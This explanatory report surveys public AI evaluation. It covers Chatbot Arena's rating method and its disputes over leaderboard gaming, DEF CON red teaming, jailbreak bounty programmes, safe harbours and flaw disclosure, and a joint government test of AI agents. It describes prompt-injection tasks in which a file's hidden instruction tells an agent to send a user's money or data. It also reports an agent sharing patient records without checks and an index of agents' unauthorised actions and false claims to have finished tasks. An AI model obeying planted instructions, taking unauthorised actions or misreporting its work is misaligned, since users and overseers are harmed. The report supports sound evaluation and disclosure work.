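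Another option, in mathematics, is to publish questions whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Epoch took the Lean versions of 50 problems from Google's Formal Conjectures project and used AI to write the other 18. The questions can be public because there is no answer key to steal, and nobody has to trust Epoch's marking of a proof. People still have to check that each Lean version states the intended problem, and Epoch warns that some may contain errors. A model might also find a published solution. Epoch treats copying one as contamination, but notes that it can be hard to tell copying from legitimate research that builds on known results.

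## Ranking models by public vote

A public vote can rank models without secret questions or an answer key. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a free website, ask two AI models the same question and choose the better answer. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site began in May 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then Arena, a company that sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks.

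### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the voter.

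Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess players and sports teams. It gives each model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles, and B beats C in 60% of theirs. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B and 2.25 times as strong as C, so it should beat C about 69% of the time ($2.25/3.25$), even if voters have never compared the two.

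The leaderboard shows these strengths on a logarithmic scale. If $R_i$ is the rating of model $i$, the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

A model that is 50 points ahead should win about 57% of votes, since $1/(1 + 10^{-0.125}) \approx 0.57$. A model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4%, and one with a 100-point lead should win 64%.

Small leads are also uncertain. For a model that faces equally strong opponents, the standard error of its rating is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes, ignoring ties. At 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena now requires, the standard error is roughly 11 points and the 95% interval extends about 21 points to each side.

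### The wrong Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick differed from the one people could download. After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*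 quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the model "experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policy.

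The policy LMArena (2025) published that September did not yet require the tested and released versions to be identical. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires this for models that appear on the leaderboard before their release. The developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. This rule would have covered Maverick, but it relies on the developer's confirmation until someone notices a difference.

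### Private versions and withdrawn scores

Meta had tried many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. To find private tests, the researchers collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer this wrongly, so the counts are approximate. The researchers found 27 versions from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, and none from academic labs.

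A developer could see how each version scored, withdraw the weak ones and publish only the score of the version it released. Singh and colleagues simulated this advantage and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the width of the bell curve from which their simulation drew scores. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

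The operators are right that luck alone adds little. By the best-of-N calculation given earlier, the best of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points after 3,000 votes each. With 27 versions and 1,000 votes each, the gain would be about 22 points. If the winner then collected 2,000 fresh votes, its first 1,000 would make up a third of the total, and the average gain would fall to about 7 points.

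A developer's versions of a model usually differ, so fresh votes do not remove the advantage of picking the one voters like best. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, calls this selection part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the developer releases the winning version and readers only want to know what Arena's visitors prefer, but it is a problem if readers take the score as a measure of general quality.

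Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The operators replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their gap is ordinary noise. But a developer allowed to hide the lower score would still have finished four places higher.

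The operators also denied favouring large companies. They said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They added that Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of these were part of Singh and colleagues' own experiments. The operators promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several versions, so smaller developers could easily have missed this before.

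LMArena's claim that it had always published results only for publicly available models is hard to reconcile with Maverick. Willison complained that LMArena's first replies also failed to address the main issue, the hidden scores of withdrawn versions. The operators have still not accepted Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation, to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions and withdraw them. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This addresses lucky scores, but the scores of withdrawn versions remain hidden.

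### Unequal shares of data

Arena's visitors also supply developers with useful training data. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They put the combined share at 29.7% for the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models.

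LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, not the 8.8% reported in the paper. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. Adding the paper's two groups of open models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The objection does not change the paper's finding that two companies received about 40% of the data.

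One cause was how often the site showed each model. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, whereas the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%. The operators said they showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. They also adjust the ratings for unequal exposure, but developers whose models appear less often still get less data. Under the current policy, public models normally have an equal chance of appearing.

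To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
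|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins rose by a relative 112%, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, fell slightly. LMArena fairly objected that the result does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses no human votes. The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data can teach a model to do well on Arena's kind of prompts without improving its general knowledge. Arena data may also help a model with the exact questions, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

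### Models that disappear

Arena also retires models from battles. Its code listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models. These included 80% of proprietary models and 88% or 89% of open ones, a modest difference.

Retiring models can distort the ratings of those that remain. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that battles take place under similar conditions, but the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on a kind of task that was common early on, and 20% of the time on a kind that became common later. When the researchers retired D halfway through, B was ranked too high because it kept its early wins and never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger.

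The simulation shows that this can happen, but it does not measure how many of Arena's real rankings were wrong. Arena's operators did not dispute the number of retired models. They promised to mark these models, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

### False votes

Anyone can vote, so a model's supporters or developer can try to cheat. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that attackers could, at low cost, work out which model had written an anonymous answer and vote accordingly. They also cite Zhao and colleagues (2024) and Min and colleagues (2025) on ways to inflate a ranking with dishonest votes.

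New models are the most vulnerable to false votes because they have few honest ones. If a model has won half of 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, 100 false wins raise its share to 54.5% and its rating by about 32 points. With 10,000 honest votes, the same 100 false wins add only about 3 points, though that is still enough to change the order of two leading models that are 2 points apart.

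Arena's defences include software that distinguishes people from bots, limits on votes from one internet address, and a search for malicious users. It also removes suspicious votes before it publishes data. Removing them is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from measuring how common cheating is or how much gets through. In 2025 LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July, but in later versions of its policy it commits to publishing only "a fraction" of the platform's data.

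Honest votes can also be biased. In March 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that people in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena estimates both effects from the votes and removes them from the ratings.

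### Investors and customers

Arena is now a large business. It raised $100 million in May 2025, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. It raised another $150 million in January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that a third round in October, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, valued the company at $3.1 billion. The venture arms of Salesforce and Dell also took part.

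Arena earns its money by selling detailed evaluations to AI labs and other companies, a service it launched in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that revenue from the service was running at $100 million a year by June 2026. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with but did not say what each pays.

Arena depends on labs for its income, which gives it a reason to keep rules that they like, such as the right to withdraw a bad score, though Singh and colleagues did not accuse it of selling places on its leaderboard. Arena could ease this concern by listing its paying customers beside the rankings, much as Epoch AI discloses OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

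### What voters can and cannot judge

A vote on Arena records which answer a visitor preferred. This is useful for judging tone, clarity and whether the model understood the request, which have no answer key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the site, found in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

Surge AI, a competitor, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that made up something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has an interest in finding fault with unpaid voters, and sensible people can disagree when choosing among four buttons. But the example shows a real weakness, because people often ask about things they don't know and can't tell a correct answer from a confident mistake without looking it up. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards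 measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. This is too sweeping for a request such as a short poem, where the reader's preference is most of what matters, but it describes the risk with medical or legal questions well.

The voters also chose to visit a website for comparing AI models, and many are software developers. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A hospital or law firm choosing a model would need a test with its own kind of questions.

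Votes are an even weaker measure of safety. A visitor who asks for something dangerous may well prefer the model that helps over the one that refuses. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations will hardly affect a rating, however serious it is.

Since June 2026, Arena has measured more than preference, ranking agents partly by what happens while they work, such as whether users have to correct them. At first, the correction measure counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September.

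In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. The index is closer to a safety test than a vote is, but its evidence comes from the tasks visitors give the agents, and few visitors are trying to make a model do something dangerous.

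## Open red teaming, bounties and protection for uninvited testers

Outside Arena, many members of the public try to make models misbehave and report what they find. Some do this at public events, while others compete for bounties, which are payments for reporting faults, or apply to a developer for subsidised research access. Anyone else can test a released model from an ordinary account without asking permission, but they run some risk of losing the account or being sued.

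### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make language models misbehave at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The nonprofits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event with AI Village, a group of security specialists, and with support from the White House. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible, such as getting a model to make a mistake in arithmetic or invent a mountain range. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, although the message count in its headline is slightly higher.

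Participants submitted their successes to a panel of independent judges, who awarded points. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. ITPro Today reports success rates for several kinds of task.

| What the model had to do | Share of submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Make a mathematical error | 76% |
| Give false geographic information | 61% |
| Give false legal information | 45% |
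| Overcorrect for bias | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

These figures don't show how often the models fail. Participants made only 2,702 submissions, about one for every six conversations, and presumably left out most attempts they knew had failed. The tasks also differ in how easy they are to judge. Anyone can recognise a wrong sum, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot has excused forced labour.

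The organisers learned that ordinary users can get false answers without attacking a model. People tell chatbots what they believe, and the models tend to agree. Chowdhury, who led the design of the tasks, concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm people's misconceptions.

The exercise could not show which developer's model was safest. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not name the company behind each answer. Some companies also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Staff from Google and Cohere, which both had models in the contest, helped write the analysis.

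AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* acknowledges that single bad answers help testers decide where to look but don't measure a model's performance. At the 2024 event, the organisers asked for proper evaluations, which participants built with Inspect. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's documentation. Independent experts were available to help settle disputes.

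Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes another event, in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional Asian languages.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Most bounties for AI faults concern jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

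| Programme | Who may join | What is in scope | Payment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public, by application | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account restrictions | Reportedly up to $7,500 | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Universal jailbreaks for biology, in GPT-5.6 | $50,000, or less for partial success | Non-disclosure agreement |
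| Anthropic model safety bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against dangerous requests | Sliding scale, at Anthropic's discretion | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Jailbreaks for hacking, in Claude Fable 5 | None | Tester may publish after agreeing the timing |

OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty in March. The $7,500 figure comes from *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, an article on the news aggregator Briefly, and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

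The secrecy terms are strict. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes an OpenAI rule that makes all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. Anthropic's model safety bounty bars participants from disclosing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed the fault. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are outside testers who would benefit from looser rules, but the wording they quote supports their complaint.

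Anthropic's programme for hacking is much more open, and testers may report the same jailbreak to other companies. It began after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, days after the model launched in June 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that the programme is more open because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. Another possible reason is that the details of a biological jailbreak are more dangerous to publish. That would justify secrecy about the method, but not a ban on saying that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic had fixed it.

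Some developers also offer researchers subsidised credits or deeper access to released models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) complain that these programmes often don't notify rejected applicants. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants. The evidence comes from informal discussions among people who do such research, so it can't show how common these problems were. But a company that chooses which researchers to support can favour friendly ones.

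### How rules and prizes steer testers

OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule keeps out reports that staff would struggle to reproduce, but it also excludes some serious faults. A criminal who tries an attack with a 10% success rate on 1,000 users will succeed about 100 times. OpenAI's staff could reproduce such a fault, since 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$).

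The size and form of a prize also matter. In the spring 2026 round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the program's biology questions. Someone who found a different universal jailbreak a day later had no guarantee of payment, although OpenAI would have needed to fix both. A method that worked on one question could earn only a discretionary award, even if an attacker needed only that answer. The round also covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, so it gave people no reason to look for weaknesses that appeared only in ChatGPT.

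Bias and other social harms fit badly into these programmes. OpenAI will consider paying for a fault outside its listed categories if the fault leads directly to user harm and has a clear, separate fix. A chatbot that gives slightly worse career advice to women would probably not qualify, because no single patch could correct the bias. The DEF CON organisers, however, based their tasks on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so participants did look for discrimination.

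### Testing without an invitation

When a developer invites an evaluator to test an unreleased model, their contract permits the tests. Uninvited testers are bound by the same terms as any other customer, which usually forbid attempts to produce harmful content, whatever the reason. If they break those terms, the developer can close their accounts or sue them.

By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he showed its model could copy existing images. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees and may be unable to open a new account because the company has blocked their credit card and email address. Researchers can also lose access to a model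 they need for other work.

The legal risk in the United States comes mainly from two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who access its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how these laws apply to someone who only types unusual requests into a chatbot, but OpenAI has raised the issue. In defending itself against a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

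These risks also affect what researchers choose to study. Longpre and colleagues found that most of this research concerned OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, or Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own computers without an account. Some researchers also chose milder tests over ones that might produce offensive or dangerous output.

### Two kinds of safe harbour

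A safe harbour is a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues propose one against lawsuits and another against losing access to the model, because a promise not to sue is little help to a researcher who can no longer use it.

In the legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers under either law and waives the usage terms that would forbid their work. In return, researchers must respect users' privacy, avoid damaging systems, report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer must not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. A company can't protect anyone from criminal charges, however. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy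 may not cover studies of bias or hate speech.

The technical safe harbour covers access. One version lets universities or nonprofits approve researchers and give them special accounts, with each organisation responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. In the other version, the developer keeps control of access but offers a transparent appeal to researchers whose accounts it suspends, ideally with independent review.

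Developers have made more progress on the legal side. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although its limits remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. A May 2026 record of Anthropic's old disclosure programme on HackerOne's site lists the general safe harbour for security research as active but leaves the entry for the AI version blank. Anthropic had already moved reporting to a newer programme, so the blank entry doesn't show that it rejected the AI version.

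Protection against losing access has advanced less. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven companies (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney), and Midjourney suspended the most researchers. Legal protection also has gaps. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so the safe harbours attached to those programmes may not cover people who report jailbreaks.

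### One flaw in three companies' models

A fault in one model often affects others trained in similar ways. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by more than 30 researchers, proposes handling such faults with a standard report, legal and technical safe harbours for the people who submit it, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that passes reports to the companies concerned. Stanford HAI summarises the proposal in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025).

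Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tester writes one report that identifies the models, describes the fault and explains how to reproduce it. Developers need to know which version of a model the tester used and how the tester reached it, because people can use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. They also need to know whether the jailbreak is already public, because a public jailbreak is more urgent to fix.

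The center then labels the report and sends it to all three developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how this could work with subscriptions. Meta, for example, would receive every report labeled "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. Each developer reproduces the flaw and works on a fix, while the tester keeps the method confidential for the agreed period. Afterwards, the public can see what the flaw was and what each company did about it.

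At present the tester has to approach each company separately, and may find no suitable channel at any of them. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's open programme accepts the tester's jailbreak only if it concerns hacking with Fable 5. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a form for illegal content, neither with space to explain the method. If the tester joins a private bounty, the non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from telling the other two companies. Writing to a company directly may achieve nothing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

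Even if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would all accept a report of the same fault, the paperwork discourages people from filing it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Anthropic's form had 5 required fields, Google's 8 or 9 and OpenAI's security form 4, so reporting to all three meant filling in 17 or 18. The researchers built a single form that can send one report to many organisations, with 6 required fields and up to 30 in total. It doesn't accept sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess even as evidence, and directs people to the authorities instead.

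FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), it delivered reports to only a few organisations. It also does less than the proposed center would, because it does not store reports centrally. This protects the reports from theft, but it means FLARE-AI can't show the public whether a developer fixed a reported flaw.

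### Malicious testers, weak reports and early disclosure

The main worry about safe harbours is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, and that anyone who breaks the rules loses it. HackerOne likewise excludes research done for extortion. Judging testers by their conduct works well for most subjects, since someone who pretends to study bias gains little, but it works badly for biological weapons, where a malicious tester could have the dangerous answer before anyone reviewed what they did. For those tests, it makes sense to approve people first, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although independent approval would be fairer to the companies' critics.

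Easier reporting could also overwhelm developers with weak reports. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) noted that many of the reports companies received described problems that attackers could not exploit widely. A form that sends one report to dozens of organisations could make this worse. Its designers hope that structured questions will help staff sort reports quickly, but they have not yet measured whether they do. A common severity scale would also help. Anthropic has published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. If developers alone apply the scale, though, they can still play down embarrassing reports, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals.

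The hardest problem is when to publish. A working jailbreak can help attackers if it becomes public before the developers fix it, and the risk of a leak grows with every company that receives the report. But if testers must stay silent forever, customers and governments can't tell how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that testers keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable deadline. The deadline is essential when several companies share a flaw, because otherwise the slowest could delay publication indefinitely.

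## Contributing to tests without controlling them

In a developer's bounty programme, outsiders find the faults, but the developer sets the rules and decides what happens to their reports. Control can be just as uneven in projects that no developer runs. For example, in July 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes published a joint test of AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote some of the tasks, and Singapore's ran the models.

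### The 2025 test of AI agents

The network had already run joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The second, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), examined whether results change with the language of the test. All ten members except the United States took part in the third. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking.

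The fraud and leakage tests had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so the agent's actions had no real effects.

Kenya, the network's only African member, wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. These tasks made up about an eighth of those on fraud. Its staff also translated material into Swahili. Singapore ran the tests on its own platform, and the Kenyan staff then read the Swahili transcripts and marked whether the agent had behaved safely. The larger of two models passed 51% of the tasks and the smaller 20%. In one kind of failure, the larger model shared patient records for "research purposes"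 without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed.

Two other language models judged the same transcripts, and each disagreed with the Kenyan staff on more than a third of them. Across the exercise, the judges usually erred by being too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. They disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so automatic scores alone would have been least reliable in those languages.

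### Power, access, adequacy and independence

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use Kenya's role to distinguish contributing to a test from controlling it. The first of their framework's four dimensions is power, which has two parts. Design authority covers the choice of harms, tasks, measures and scoring. Infrastructure authority covers computers, data, funding and access to models.

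| Dimension | Question | Kenya in the 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Power over design | Who decides what to test and how to score it? | Kenya wrote tasks, but Singapore led the scoring and analysis |
| Power over infrastructure | Who controls the computers and the models? | Singapore ran Kenya's tasks |
| Access | On what terms, and for how long? | Through the exercise only, with no published terms for renewal |
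| Adequacy | Is the test rigorous, and does it suit the place? | Regional fraud tasks, but weak automatic judging in Kiswahili |
| Independence | Can the evaluator publish, repeat and continue the work? | Credited co-authors, but no documented right to rerun the tests |

Design authority can mean setting the rules of a test or only supplying tasks within someone else's rules. Kenya supplied tasks but did not set the rules. Adan and colleagues combine the two kinds of power into four configurations.

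| Configuration | Who controls the design | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | African hospitals that supplied fetal ultrasound scans to a study in Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | AfroBench, a benchmark of African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part, on a tight budget | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that tested speech recognition with a foundation grant |
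| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office in the 2025 exercise |

The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of powerful hardware does not explain why the hospitals in five countries only collected images. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, was one of three network members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Adan and colleagues found no record that the office designed any part of those tests.

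They also class Kenya's work as extractive collaboration, a harsh name for an exercise that made Kenyan staff co-authors and included their own tasks. The label depends only on who held authority, not on whether anyone was exploited or what the participants gained.

### Twelve projects and three joint exercises

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and resolved disagreements by discussion. To test whether the pattern came from poverty or from the way institutes share work, they also coded every member's role in the three joint exercises. This gave 29 records because the United States missed the third exercise.

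They placed four of the African projects under extractive collaboration, five under dependent innovation and three under constrained independence. For projects that ran tests, they rated the African participants' independence as none, minimal, partial or high. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti received a high rating. In SAfriSenti, South African universities studied sentiment in tweets using their own computers and paid cloud services.

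The study's main finding on these projects is that evaluators who controlled only a test's design never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly explain this, but the definitions almost guarantee it. A project counts as highly independent only if the evaluator also controls how the tests run. If someone else can withdraw the infrastructure, the rating is partial at best. The cases are useful descriptions of how teams worked, but they can't confirm that high independence requires more than control over design.

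Some codes are also close calls. Under the rules, free computing credits from a company count as partial infrastructure authority. Lelapa AI, a South African company that used Microsoft's credits, received that code, but AfroBench, which used credits from Google and OpenAI, did not. A likely reason is that Lelapa tested a model it built. But 10 of the 12 models in AfroBench are open, so nobody can withdraw them from researchers who have downloaded them.

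The joint exercises provide better evidence, because most members are rich countries. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Among the others, Australia ran tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three. Canada is a high-income country, so national income can't fully explain the division of work. Still, four institutes outside the leading group contributed new tasks, measures or test variations to the 2025 exercise, and only Kenya among them did not also run models.

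The documents don't show why Kenya and Canada didn't have a larger role. They may have preferred to work on translation and analysis, they may have lacked staff, or the leaders may never have offered them more. They may also have run tests that the reports left out. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so the role is blank in seven of the 29 records. Official accounts also sometimes disagree. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan among the leaders of the 2025 exercise, while Adan and colleagues code it as a contributor. Their planned interviews could settle some of these questions.

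Adan and colleagues add that the automatic judges did worst in the languages of the participants with the least control, though they do not claim that one caused the other. A result in their appendix weakens this pattern. In the February 2025 exercise, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests.

### Benchmarks that African researchers designed

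The Masakhane research community began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning school. Its 2020 paper *Masakhane* lists ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", as first author to represent everyone involved.

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how Masakhane worked. Anyone could join without qualifications, and more than 400 people from at least 20 countries did. They voted on meeting agendas, and contributors chose the language pairs they valued most, whereas in most benchmarks with many contributors the organisers set the rules and volunteers supply questions. Masakhane's members produced 46 translation benchmarks. They relied on Google for computing, through its Colab service and a Google Cloud grant.

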